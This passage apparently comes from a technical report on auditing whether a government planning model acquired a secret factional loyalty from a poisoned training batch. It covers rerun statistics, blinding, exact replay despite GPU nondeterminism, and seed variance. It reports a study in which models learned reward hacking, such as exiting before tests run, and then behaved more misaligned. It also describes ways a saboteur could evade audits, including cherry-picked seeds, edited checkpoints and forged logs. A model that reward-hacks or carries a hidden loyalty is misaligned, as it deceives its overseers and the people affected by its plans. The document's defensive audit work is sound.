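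*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) shows how to handle the statistics when runs are few. Jose and Stastny studied *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward by cheating, for example by making a program exit before the tests run. Models that learn to cheat this way can start to behave badly in general. Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. They hoped that a model trained to treat cheating as acceptable would learn to cheat without behaving badly in other ways. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so cheating was rewarded.

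It didn't work. The models approved of reward hacking when asked, as intended, but after learning to cheat, they scored higher for misalignment than cheating models that had never seen the documents. The four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

The error bars in the paper's main chart come from pooling the test results of all the runs in each group. Jose and Stastny acknowledge that this can understate the differences between runs, so in an appendix they reduce each run to a single score and use an *exact permutation test*. There are 126 ways to choose four of the nine runs, and if the documents made no difference, each set of four would be equally likely to have the four highest scores. The four runs with the documents have the four highest scores, which gives a p-value of 1/126, or 0.008. With so few runs, this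 is the smallest p-value possible, however many test questions the researchers add. When they drop one of the three evaluations, the p-value rises to 0.016.

Pooling could badly mislead the ministry. Say that five reference reruns favour the faction in 56% of pairs on average, and five clean reruns in 53%. Pooling gives 3,000 pairs on each side, and the gap of three points looks like 2.3 standard errors, which most people would call significant. For R runs tested on M pairs each, the standard error of a group's average is really:

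√(s²/R + 0.25/(R × M))

where s is the standard deviation between seeds. More test pairs shrink only the second term. If s is six points, the standard error of the gap is about four points, and a gap of three is nothing remarkable.

Other researchers have adopted the same rule. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, warns against treating 200 test questions as 200 training seeds. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) counts checkpoints from one run, and further runs that start from them, as repeated measurements of that run. But the rule is expensive to follow. Baines and colleagues say most of their results rest on a single model because testing one model many times costs little compared with retraining.

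Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) broke the rule in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* by treating the last five checkpoints of each of ten runs as 50 samples. They measured the effect of removing one image from a small training set and found that random variation between models was usually large enough to hide it. Counting too many samples makes noise look smaller than it is, so the mistake doesn't undermine their conclusion.

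The ministry's reruns all start from the same checkpoint, saved before the model trained on the batch. Ten reruns therefore sample the later training ten times but everything before it only once. That is enough to judge whether the batch mattered to this model, but it is much weaker evidence of what would happen if the ministry started again from random weights.

### Fixing the measure and hiding the labels

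A set of reruns also gives the investigators more chances to fool themselves. Suppose three of ten clean reruns score 61%, 59% and 58%, and the other seven score near 50%. One rerun favours the faction if the bar is 60%, but three do if it is 57%. An investigator who already believes there was a saboteur will find reasons to choose the higher bar. Even an honest change of method can affect the results a lot. In one experiment, Feng and colleagues used a cautious automatic detector to measure how often eight retrained models admitted failure, and got rates from 6% to 63%. Calibrating the detector against blind readings of the answers changed the range to 17% to 100%.

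The investigators should fix the number of reruns in advance, along with the test and the bar, because anyone who keeps retraining until an even-handed model turns up will soon get one. If p0 is 0.3, the chance of getting one within two tries is 91%. They should also decide beforehand what to do with a run that crashes or produces a model too poor to plan anything.

The graders already can't see officers' names, and they shouldn't know which model wrote an answer either. Someone outside the investigation can mix the answers from the planning model, the clean reruns and the reference reruns, and keep the record of which model wrote each one until the grading is finished. Green and colleagues recommend withholding facts in this way because even honest investigators tend to see what they expect. For example, a death looks more suspicious to someone who knows that the suspect was on duty.

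*Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* reports that earlier medical reviews found that assessors who knew which treatment a patient had received could exaggerate its effect by 27% to 68%, depending on the outcome. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a larger review, found bias in the same direction but rated most of that evidence as low certainty. The planning model's graders probably have at least as much room for bias as doctors do, because comparing two plans for thoroughness requires judgement. Hiding the labels takes very little effort compared with a training run.

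### The objection that nobody starts from scratch

The obvious objection to the Bayesian example is that investigators rarely consider every value of p0 equally likely. The ministry has trained models before and knows its guidance and graders, so it probably has an opinion about whether they would produce favouritism on their own.

That is true, and it makes the calculation more useful, because past models can substitute for reruns. Suppose the ministry has 20 earlier models from similar recipes, runs the 600 pairs on each, and finds that none favours the faction. If those recipes were equivalent to the clean one, these results are as informative as 20 clean reruns. The multiplier becomes 0.9 × 22, and the chance of tampering is 69% before the ministry retrains anything. One clean rerun that also lacked the loyalty would raise it only to 70%. If three of the 20 had favoured the faction, the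 chance before any rerun would be 35%.

Even with good prior knowledge, a single rerun can't answer the question on its own. Most of the evidence comes from the past models, which are themselves a set of completed runs.

Deciding which earlier models are similar enough is difficult. An earlier model is informative if the same kind of officers graded it under the same guidance. If faction officers took over the grading last year, older models are poor evidence about this one. Feng and colleagues found that the type of behaviour matters too. When nothing in training determined when a model should use a stock phrase, its frequency varied widely between runs, but when they tied the phrase to an explicit cue, almost every run used it correctly. If a ministry has since replaced "the responsible command" with a precise rule, its older models will probably be a poor guide. Smaller tests on two other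 model families, Gemma and Phi, also showed less variation, so a record from one family may not apply to another.

Investigators can roughly allow for this by counting each past model as a fraction of a rerun. If each of the 20 counts as half, the chance of tampering is 55%, the same as after ten real reruns. Nobody can say exactly what the fraction should be, but investigators can at least agree on it before they test the old models. They do have to test them, because a lack of complaints about a model is weak evidence that it was even-handed, especially if the faction's rivals had no way to compare answers.

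Past models do have one advantage over reruns, which is that their settings vary. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, objects to comparing types of model by changing only the seed, because this samples a "small biased slice" of the models that each type could produce with other settings. That slice is what the ministry wants if it is asking whether this batch changed this model, since the recipe is fixed. But the older models are the better sample if it wants to know whether its usual way of training produces favouritism.

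## The view that the original run should first be replayed exactly, and the obstacle of GPU nondeterminism

Clean reruns and reference reruns make sense only if the data, code and settings in the ministry's records really produced the planning model. Some researchers would therefore check this first, with an exact replay of the original run.

Suppose the batch was harmless, but a saboteur edited the weights of a saved checkpoint so that the model favoured the faction. A clean rerun would produce an even-handed model because nobody repeated the edit, and the investigators would wrongly blame the batch. An exact replay would also produce an even-handed model, but with the batch still included, and its weights wouldn't match the planning model's. Reference reruns would also suggest that the batch was not to blame, but the investigators would need several of them and might still conclude that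 the batch only occasionally produces favouritism. An exact replay would reveal the mismatch without statistics, provided that the hardware gives the same result every time, which it usually doesn't unless someone has taken steps to ensure it.

### The case for keeping records

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) discuss how to protect government AI systems from backdoors and secret loyalties. They want developers to keep a record of each training step, when the program adjusts the weights. The record could include the weights before and after the step, the calculated adjustments, the settings, the seeds and the examples used. They admit that storing all this at every step would be a major bottleneck. They also want developers to keep the data in storage that nobody can overwrite, require more than one person to approve any change to it, and log every filter or edit.

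A finished model can be checked more simply, by comparing hashes. A *hash* is a short string that a program computes from a file, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash. The ministry can compare the hash of the model in service with that of the approved checkpoint, which would reveal whether someone had swapped the file. During training the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne therefore call for research into training runs that outsiders can repeat exactly. They warn that auditors who can't reproduce a run "may struggle to rule out foul play". They cite Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* for the idea of auditable training. That paper is about verifying that developers follow rules on large training runs.

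Programmers have done something similar with ordinary software for over a decade. In a *reproducible build*, anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets the same program, bit for bit. Publishing the source doesn't protect users if someone has compromised the machine that compiles it, so independent builders compile it again and compare the results. Hatta (2026) argues in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that AI needs the same practice, because nobody can audit a trillion-parameter model by reading it and the only audit left is to check that the claimed inputs produce the claimed outputs. That goes too far, since the ministry found the favouritism with 600 pairs of requests and no replay, although those tests couldn't show how it got there.

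According to Hatta, a trained model depends not only on the code, data and settings, but also on the random numbers the program actually drew, the version of every piece of software down to the compiler, and the type of chip, its driver and the connections between chips. Recording the seed isn't always enough, because the scheduling of work across machines can affect which random number goes where.

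### Why the order of a sum matters

A computer stores a number with a limited number of digits and rounds whatever doesn't fit. Models often use a 16-bit format, bfloat16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Anything in between has to go up or down. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example with three numbers, 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1:

| Order of addition | After the first addition | After the second |
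|---|---|---|
| (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 | 0.0043 | 1.0078 |
| (0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, the two small numbers add up to just over half the gap, so the total rounds up. In the second, each is too small on its own to move the total away from 1. In general, (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). Using 32-bit numbers removes this particular difference, but others remain. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding 0.000001 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000, which gives zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

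Training consists largely of such sums. To decide how to adjust the weights, the program adds up contributions from many words and examples, and a graphics processor divides the work among hundreds of small processing units. In the fastest method, each unit adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The order in which the units finish depends on tiny delays, such as the time it takes to fetch data from memory, which vary from run to run. As a result, the order of addition and the last digits of the total also vary.

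Even when the software fixes the order on one machine, a different arrangement can produce a different order:

- *The number of examples or requests processed together.* Engineers call this the batch size, and it has nothing to do with the ministry's suspect batch. The software often divides a sum differently when the batch size changes.
- *The type of chip.* Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, got identical results whenever they repeated a training run on the same type of graphics processor. On three different NVIDIA types they got three different models, despite using the same seed and software version and turning on every deterministic option.
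- *The number of chips.* Each chip computes part of a sum, and the chips then combine their parts. Four chips combine them differently from two.

Software updates can have the same effect. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) note in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* that a driver sometimes assembles the final machine code when a program loads, so a new driver can change a program's results even if nobody has edited the program.

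*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that finished models gave bitwise identical results when the hardware, software, number format and division of work across chips were all the same. Training is harder to repeat because the first-come, first-served additions are common in the *backward pass*, the stage of each training step that computes how to adjust the weights.

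### When the model writes its own training data

In ordinary post-training on example answers, a rounding difference slightly changes the weights but not the data. In reinforcement learning, it can also change the data, because the model trains on answers it has just written.

Yuan and colleagues showed how easily this could happen. They gave the same questions to the same models under 12 arrangements, varying the chip type, the number of chips and the batch size. The models always chose the most probable next token, so there was no deliberate randomness. On one question, a model in one arrangement gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another arrangement the figures were 46.64% and 46.65%, so it wrote "have" instead, and all the text after that word could differ. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model using bfloat16, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems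 had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 arrangements. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation on that set disappeared.

In the ministry's reinforcement learning, a different answer may earn a different score, and the program then strengthens a different way of answering. The next answers come from a slightly different model, and the cycle repeats. The program also picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a replay has to reproduce the random draws as well as the probabilities. If people did the grading, they might not give the same marks twice.

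One way round this is to record the answers and scores and feed them back in, which suits an exact replay but wouldn't work for a clean rerun. Some developers already keep suitable logs for other reasons. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the Chinese company DeepSeek's open-weight models, the company's system saves every token as the model generates it, so that an interrupted answer can resume where it stopped. A second log records every command a model runs in its test environment and the results, and engineers can use it to replay any past session.

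Feeding in recorded answers doesn't check that the model wrote them. Someone with access to the log could insert a thorough answer to a faction officer and give it top marks, and the replay would still match the original run perfectly. To rule that out, investigators need to regenerate at least some of the answers and get the same text as in the log.

### What it takes to remove the differences

The obvious remedy is to make the processing units add their results in a fixed order, but units that finish early then have to wait for those ahead of them. Qiang and colleagues report that in FlashAttention-3, widely used software for the part of a language model that relates words to one another, the fixed order can cut the speed of the backward pass by up to 37.9%. That stage then takes up to about 1.6 times as long. A whole training run would slow down less, because they find that other operations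 usually slow down only a little when made deterministic.

DASH avoids much of the waiting by changing the order in which each unit works through its share, so that the units finish at staggered times and rarely need the same total at once. Its deterministic backward pass is up to 1.28 times as fast as FlashAttention-3's.

DeepSeek went further and made its whole training system deterministic. Each processing unit keeps its own total, and the software combines the totals in a fixed order. The company also replaced NVIDIA's standard matrix-multiplication library, whose results can change with batch size. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the loss of speed as minimal but doesn't give a single figure for the whole system. DeepSeek's system is the best evidence that exact replay is possible beyond small experiments. Google had engineered an earlier large model, PaLM, so that training resumed from any checkpoint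 would give bitwise identical results, though this required control of the entire hardware and software stack.

Reinforcement learning is harder to replay exactly because it usually involves two programs, one that generates answers quickly and one that trains on them. They do the same sums in different orders, so they compute slightly different probabilities for each token. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes how engineers made two such programs, vLLM and TorchTitan, match to the last bit. The engineers checked every operation used in generating answers and made the trainer use matching ones. They then trained Qwen3 1.7B, a small Alibaba model, on school mathematics problems. The run was 2.4 times slower than normal, and it used a single machine that alternated between generating and training, which large runs rarely do. But the model reached a higher reward in fewer steps,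 which gives developers a reason to want matching arithmetic even if they aren't worried about sabotage.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports two independent reinforcement learning runs of an 8-billion-parameter model that followed identical curves. The engineers gave each request its own seed, so that the same input and seed always produced the same token. They also had to turn on deterministic settings in the attention software, the training framework, the matrix library and the system that passes results between chips. Generating answers took 34% longer on average, and the method worked only when the model was split across at most two chips. The slowdown seems to be shrinking, as *Detent* (2026) reports generating answers for reinforcement learning at close to normal speed while keeping the results independent of batch size.

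None of this helps much if the original run wasn't deterministic. If the ministry trained the planning model with the fastest settings, no later replay can recover the order in which thousands of processing units finished. So the advice to replay first is mainly advice to developers to make their training runs deterministic before they suspect anything.

A run that used a fixed order of operations is easier to replay exactly, even if its software is no longer available. Yang and colleagues worked out the order of operations in NVIDIA's closed-source matrix library from its behaviour, then wrote their own version. Their version's results matched NVIDIA's bit for bit on three recent chip types, apart from one bug they found in NVIDIA's software.

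### Finding the first disputed step

Investigators who accept weights that only nearly match could miss tampering. An earlier scheme, *proof of learning*, compared saved checkpoints and accepted differences within a tolerance. Srivastava and colleagues point out that other researchers then found ways to forge such proofs, because a tolerance wide enough for ordinary rounding differences also leaves room for deliberate changes.

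They offer a way to get an exact match on different chips. The original run and the replay both do the arithmetic with 64-bit numbers and round each intermediate result to 32 bits. Differences between chips start in the last digits, so rounding usually removes them. This method would suit the ministry if an outside body did the replay on its own hardware.

Rounding fails when a result falls almost exactly halfway between two rounded values. As a decimal example, suppose the ministry's chip gets 0.12499 and the auditor's gets 0.12501. Rounding to two places gives 0.12 and 0.13, which are further apart than the original results. So the original trainer records which way it rounded whenever a result is close to a halfway point, and the auditor copies that choice. Other results don't need a record because both sides round them the same way.

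At regular intervals both sides also compute a hash of the weights. They arrange the hashes in a *Merkle tree* by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single hash is left at the top. If the two top hashes agree, every recorded set of weights agrees too. If they don't, the two sides compare the hashes one level down, follow the earliest branch that differs, and repeat.

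Suppose the planning model trained on its 250,000 examples in groups of 250 (*minibatches*). That is 1,000 steps, with a hash of the weights after each. About ten comparisons would find the first step at which the two sides disagree. If the weights match after step 612 but not after step 613, a third party can see who is right by redoing only step 613, which takes seconds or minutes, rather than the whole training run.

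If the ministry kept a checkpoint for step 613, it could also restart the replay from there. If everything then matches to the end, whatever the records leave out happened in that step. The program may have used different examples from those in the log, or someone may have edited the weights.

Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, from scratch, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Their method reproduced the training exactly for every pairing of the three chip types. Rounding without the recorded choices wasn't enough. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. For GPT-2, the log took up about 20 megabytes per step, although the auditor needed only about 20 corrections per step.

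These are tiny models by current standards, and the method doesn't yet cover training spread over many machines, which is how developers train large models. The auditor also has to see the data and weights, which a defence ministry may not want to show anyone.

A dishonest trainer could try to steer the model by choosing which way to round. If n roundings could go either way, there are 2ⁿ possible models. But all of them come from the agreed data and settings, so the trainer can't add an arbitrary backdoor this way. Srivastava and colleagues think the risk is small but leave it for further research.

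### Finding the first operation that went wrong

A single training step of a large model still contains an enormous number of operations. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches inside the step. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, uses the system to debug its training runs.

OpGuard compares a suspect run with a reference run that is supposed to do the same calculation. First it runs both for a few steps to find operations they share, such as normalising a layer. Then, during the real comparison, it computes a short fingerprint of the inputs and outputs of each of these operations. Finally, it lines up the two sets of fingerprints and finds the first pair that differ, and everything before that point was bitwise identical.

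The two runs can use different software if they perform the same calculation on the same inputs and add the numbers in the same order. Engineers fix the random seeds, the order of the data, the choice of algorithms and the way chips combine their results. They deliberately don't suppress variation in custom code. Zhou and colleagues count it as a bug if such code gives different results depending on which thread finishes first.

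One training run on about a thousand graphics processors shows why an exact comparison is useful. An alert went off after more than 3,000 steps, and expert engineers spent five days changing settings without finding the cause. At step 3,081, the faulty run's *loss*, the usual measure of prediction error, differed from a correct run's by only about 0.00001. Parallel threads had interfered with one another in one operation and corrupted a few numbers, and the error then spread to other chips. The bug had been in PyTorch, the standard training software, for seven years. With OpGuard, engineers traced it in about 15 minutes.

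ByteDance has used OpGuard on 20 failures that engineers couldn't easily explain, and it led them to the source of every one. In the 11 cases with good time records, finding the cause by hand had taken between four hours and two weeks. With OpGuard it took 5 to 30 minutes, although these are the engineers' own rough estimates. A separate mode, which runs continuously during training and slows it by about 1%, found 21 machines that were silently producing wrong numbers even though they had all passed the manufacturers' health checks. The normal debugging mode makes a replay take 25% to 45% longer.

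These results should make investigators cautious about a mismatch. All 11 causes were ordinary: software bugs, wrong settings or, in one case, a hardware fault. If the planning model's replay first differs at step 613, the cause could be a faulty chip in the original run, even if the records are complete and nobody tampered with anything. In one of ByteDance's cases, a failure on 1,024 machines didn't recur when engineers replayed the run on 512, because they had left out the faulty machine.

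The difference should help to distinguish these explanations. A single flipped bit looks like a hardware fault, but a change to thousands of weights that makes the model treat faction officers better is very hard to explain that way. So the investigators should run the 600 pairs on the original and replayed checkpoints from just after the first mismatch, to see whether the unrecorded change contributed to the favouritism.

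### What a matching replay leaves open

If the replay matches perfectly, the investigators have excellent evidence that the recorded inputs produced the planning model, but they still don't know whether someone poisoned those inputs.

This is a serious limitation, because Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned training data the main route for an attacker. They worry less about direct edits to the weights, at least crude ones, because a sudden jump in the loss would reveal them. They also worry about someone swapping in a different model, but comparing hashes can catch that once training is over. So replay works best against attacks that they consider less likely or that can often be caught with less compute.

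A replay also can't detect that someone chose the seed to get a particular result. If p0 is 0.1, a person who secretly trains ten models on clean data has a 65% chance of getting at least one that favours the faction. They can then hand over that model with its true seed and complete records, and the replay will match. To prevent this, the ministry could have someone outside the training team draw the seed before the run starts. It would also need a log of every run on its chips, including abandoned ones.

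What replay does achieve is to force tampering into the open. If the records have to reproduce the weights exactly, a saboteur can't train on hidden examples or edit a checkpoint and leave it out of the log. The poisoned examples or the extra line of code must be somewhere in the files, where an investigator can look for them and leave them out of a clean rerun. (This assumes that nobody has compromised the training tools themselves, since a replay with the same tools would repeat whatever they did.)

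### Why a clean rerun drifts away from the original

Even with deterministic hardware and the original seed, a clean rerun does not isolate what the 4,000 examples taught, because removing the batch also causes many differences unrelated to their content.

If the program shuffled the suspect examples in with the rest, each minibatch of 250 contains four of them on average, and the first minibatch has a 98% chance of containing at least one. So the two runs almost certainly have slightly different weights after one step. From then on, each run calculates its adjustments from different weights, and the difference can grow.

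Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained the same network twice with every source of randomness fixed, but before the second run they changed one weight in the first layer by a single bit, the smallest change 32-bit arithmetic allows. The second network ended up substantially different from the first. They concluded that any change to the weights, including a rounding difference, will lead to at least this much variation between models.

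*A PDE-based Explanation of Extreme Numerical Sensitivities and Edge of Stability* (2022) describes a check that rules out a forgotten source of randomness as the reason its training runs differed. With every seed fixed and no disturbance, repeated runs had exactly the same accuracy at every point measured. When the researchers changed only the rounding errors, the runs diverged.

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) compares the effect with that of changing the seed. In its experiment, the two networks in each pair were trained with the same seed, but one had a single weight multiplied by 1.001. After 128 passes through the data, they gave different answers on 5.14% of test examples, almost the same as the 5.19% for pairs with different seeds.

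That was for long training runs, however. In short ones, the altered weight led to much less disagreement than a new seed did. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that even extremely small changes reliably make two runs diverge if made during an early, chaotic phase of training, but that the effect shrinks rapidly when they are made later. Srivastava and colleagues found that switching chip types changed the final weights and outputs much less than shuffling the data differently.

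The planning model's reruns begin after pretraining, and post-training is comparatively short, so drift may be milder than in the experiments that started from random weights. Keeping the original seed may therefore bring the clean rerun somewhat closer to the original run. But this is not assured, because removing 1.6% of the data alters nearly every step rather than making a single tiny change.

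Drift also means that a failed replay can still be useful. If it failed only because of rounding differences, the investigators have trained another model on the full recipe, and it may have drifted far enough to be nearly as informative as a reference rerun with a new seed. They can test it on the same 600 pairs.

They can also measure drift directly. They would remove 4,000 randomly chosen reviewed examples, leave the suspect batch in, and train again with the original seed. The new model will differ from the planning model for much the same incidental reasons as a clean rerun would. If it prefers the faction's officers in about 68% of pairs, as the planning model did, drift becomes a less likely explanation for an even-handed clean rerun. If the favouritism disappears even with the batch still there, an even-handed clean rerun would be very weak evidence that the batch caused the favouritism.

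## How much a model's dispositions depend on the random seed

A new seed can change what a model learns from the ministry's training because usually more than one way of answering does well. Faction officers hold most of the command posts, so a model that attended to officers' duties and one that attended to their faction might answer nearly all the requests in the 246,000 reviewed examples alike and earn the same reward. Chance details set by the seed, such as the order of the examples, can then determine which rule the model learns.

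Researchers call this *underspecification*, meaning that the training data and settings fit more than one rule equally well. The ministry's vague guidance contributes to it, but clear guidance wouldn't remove it if duties and faction still coincided throughout the data.

The rules give different results only in cases unlike the training data, which researchers call *out-of-distribution*. The 600 pairs are such cases because they change an officer's faction and leave the request alone. A hidden loyalty can escape notice if it affects only such cases. If it affected routine work, somebody would probably have caught it before the model went into service. So if ten retrained models do equally well at routine planning, that is hardly any evidence that they treat the faction alike.

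### Agents with equal skill and different goals

In 2022 Di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent by reinforcement learning to find a yellow line in a maze. When they put it in mazes with a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem. If its designers had wanted it to look for lines, it had learned the wrong goal and was pursuing it competently, which is known as *goal misgeneralisation*.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment with more than 1,000 agents. They shrank the maze to 5×5 squares, removed the dead ends, and redrew the objects because the agent often couldn't see the line in the original images. These changes cut a training run from about 40 hours of GPU time to 40 minutes.

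The experiment began with 100 agents, each trained for 10 million steps to reach a yellow line. The agents differed only in their random seed, which set both the network's starting weights and the training mazes. Every agent then ran the same 1,000 new mazes, each containing two objects. Skill was the average number of steps to reach an object, about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random. Preference was the share of mazes in which the agent reached a given object first. An agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so 80% counted as a full preference.

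Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, and several had no preference. When the researchers made the line green, many of the same agents preferred the line, others still preferred the gem, and most were as skilful as before. When the line was blue, some agents lost much of their skill.

An agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent could earn full reward by learning to find the yellow line through either the red or the green grid. An agent that relied on green would also go for a green line, while one that relied on red wouldn't detect that line and would go for the gem. The apparent preference for shape was therefore mostly an arbitrary choice of colour grid.

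A second batch of 100 agents, trained on plain black backgrounds, supports this. They split roughly evenly between a red and a green line, though many had no strong preference. That choice accounted for 56% of the variation in how they chose between a yellow gem and a red line. But one agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well.

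Anyone who had tested the first 100 agents only with the red line would have concluded that agents trained with different seeds nearly always behave the same way. The ministry could make the same mistake if its 600 pairs happen not to distinguish between the rules its models have learned.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, then tested them on 11 pairs of objects and looked for oddities. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. With a single case, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. The researchers list nine agents that were odd in some way, nearly 2% of the batch, excluding one whose oddity they attribute to chance. Finding some oddity is therefore much easier than finding a particular one specified in advance.

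One result went against the researchers' explanation. They trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, which shows up in only one colour grid, and expected them all to learn the same thing. But when these agents were given a yellow line and a red gem, they too split roughly evenly, and the researchers couldn't explain why. The researchers couldn't predict when seeds would disagree even in a toy maze they had built, so a ministry shouldn't be confident that it can work out p0 by reasoning about its training recipe.

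### Language models that learned different rules

Language models had already shown the same pattern. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer that gives the verdict. On ordinary test questions, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two models gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

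The researchers then used questions designed to expose the shortcut of assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor." Accuracy on questions like this ranged from 0% to 66.2%, while guessing would get 50%.

The models were reasonably consistent across seeds on five of the six categories of trick question, and nearly all the disagreement was in the sixth. BERT is tiny by current standards, but the experiment resembles the ministry's plan in that every run fine-tuned a shared checkpoint, and the shared pretraining didn't prevent the disagreement.

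Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization*, trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to accept or reject strings of brackets. They made the training data ambiguous on purpose. Every acceptable string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and nested them properly, and every unacceptable string had neither property, so a model could learn either to count brackets or to check their nesting. Testing a model on a closing bracket followed by an opening one shows which it learned, because the numbers match but the nesting is wrong.

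All 270 models scored at least 99% on familiar strings. A fuller account of the experiment, *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), reports that they diverged on 1,000 strings with matching numbers of opening and closing brackets but bad nesting. One cluster of models accepted nearly all of these strings, another rejected most of them, and a small third cluster judged them by the first bracket alone. The third cluster can't have used that rule on familiar strings, because it would have misclassified half of the unacceptable ones, so the models' high scores there didn't reveal it.

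The researchers trained 15 models for each of 18 combinations of settings, and the seed mattered more for some combinations than for others. Models with one layer never learned nesting, whatever the seed. Models with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the settings and the seed. LSTMs, an older type of network, consistently learned nesting. The effect of the seed therefore depends on the particular training recipe, so the ministry can't take a value of p0 from somebody else's experiment.

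Some models never settle on a rule. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), a study of how transformers learn grammar, reports that accuracy on familiar sentences was steady during training and similar for all seeds. With some seeds, though, accuracy on unfamiliar sentences kept rising and falling as the model alternated between competing rules. For such a model, the result depends on when training stops.

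The ministry can check for this by running the 600 pairs on several late checkpoints of each model. If the planning model scored 68% at the end but 52% shortly before, its favouritism depends partly on when training stopped.

### A spread around one average, or two clusters

Models trained with different seeds can scatter around one average or fall into separate groups. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, found both patterns. They fine-tuned image models to tell whether two objects in a picture were the same, then tested them on kinds of object the models hadn't trained on. They trained each model five times with different seeds.

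The best model, trained on pictures of squiggles, scored nearly 100% on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs with four of the five seeds, but did much worse on all three with the fifth. Another model, trained on handwritten characters, did well with three seeds and much worse with two. No other combination of model and training pictures showed such a gap on all three tests. The usual practice of reporting the median would have hidden the bad seeds, since the best model's medians on the three tests were between 96.7% and 99.1%. With only five runs, though, one failure is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 72%.

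Clusters also appear in the weights. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) compared fine-tuned text classifiers by mixing the weights of two models in varying proportions. Mixtures of two models from the same cluster worked about as well as the originals, but mixtures of models from different clusters had much higher loss. Each cluster also handled unfamiliar sentences in a different way. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), sorting McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERTs by this method gives almost the same two groups as sorting them by whether they relied on the shortcut.

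The two patterns have very different consequences for someone with only one clean rerun. Suppose the ministry's clean reruns would average 55% on the 600 pairs.

If the rerun scores scatter around their average with a standard deviation of six points, a score as high as the planning model's 68% comes up once or twice in a hundred runs. A single rerun that scores 52% is then useful, because it suggests an average between 40% and 64%, which makes 68% look unusual. This requires the ministry to already have a good estimate of the scatter from earlier models.

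Suppose instead that seven reruns in ten score about 50% and three in ten score about 68%. The average is still 55%, but no rerun scores close to that. The one the ministry pays for will probably score 50% and seem to settle the matter, even though the same recipe produces a model as partial as the original three times in ten. A single result can't show that there are two clusters, and even three reruns would all land in the lower one about a third of the time. The clusters do make it easier to choose a bar, because 60% falls in the gap between them and moving it slightly wouldn't change any verdict.

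Removing the batch could either lower every model's score a little or leave both clusters where they are and move some seeds from one to the other. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) observed the second effect when they varied the training data. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small Alibaba model, gave its last attention layer and its output layer new random weights, and continued training it on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

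When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the models scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10%, the models split into a cluster scoring near zero and a cluster scoring at or above 25%, the score for guessing. When questions made up more than 20% of the mixture, all 80 models scored roughly 25% or higher. The split at 10% also appeared in the loss (p < 0.001), so it wasn't caused by marking answers as either right or wrong.

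This was a skill rather than a disposition, but the ministry's batch could work the same way. Its 4,000 examples might be enough to teach favouritism under some seeds but not others. In that case p1 would be well below 1 even though the batch was the cause.

### The case that seeds hardly matter

Keller Jordan's *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* makes the best case that people exaggerate differences between seeds. Jordan trained 60,000 copies of an image classifier with identical settings. On the usual test images, the most and least accurate copies differed by 1.4 percentage points, which makes some seeds look better than others.

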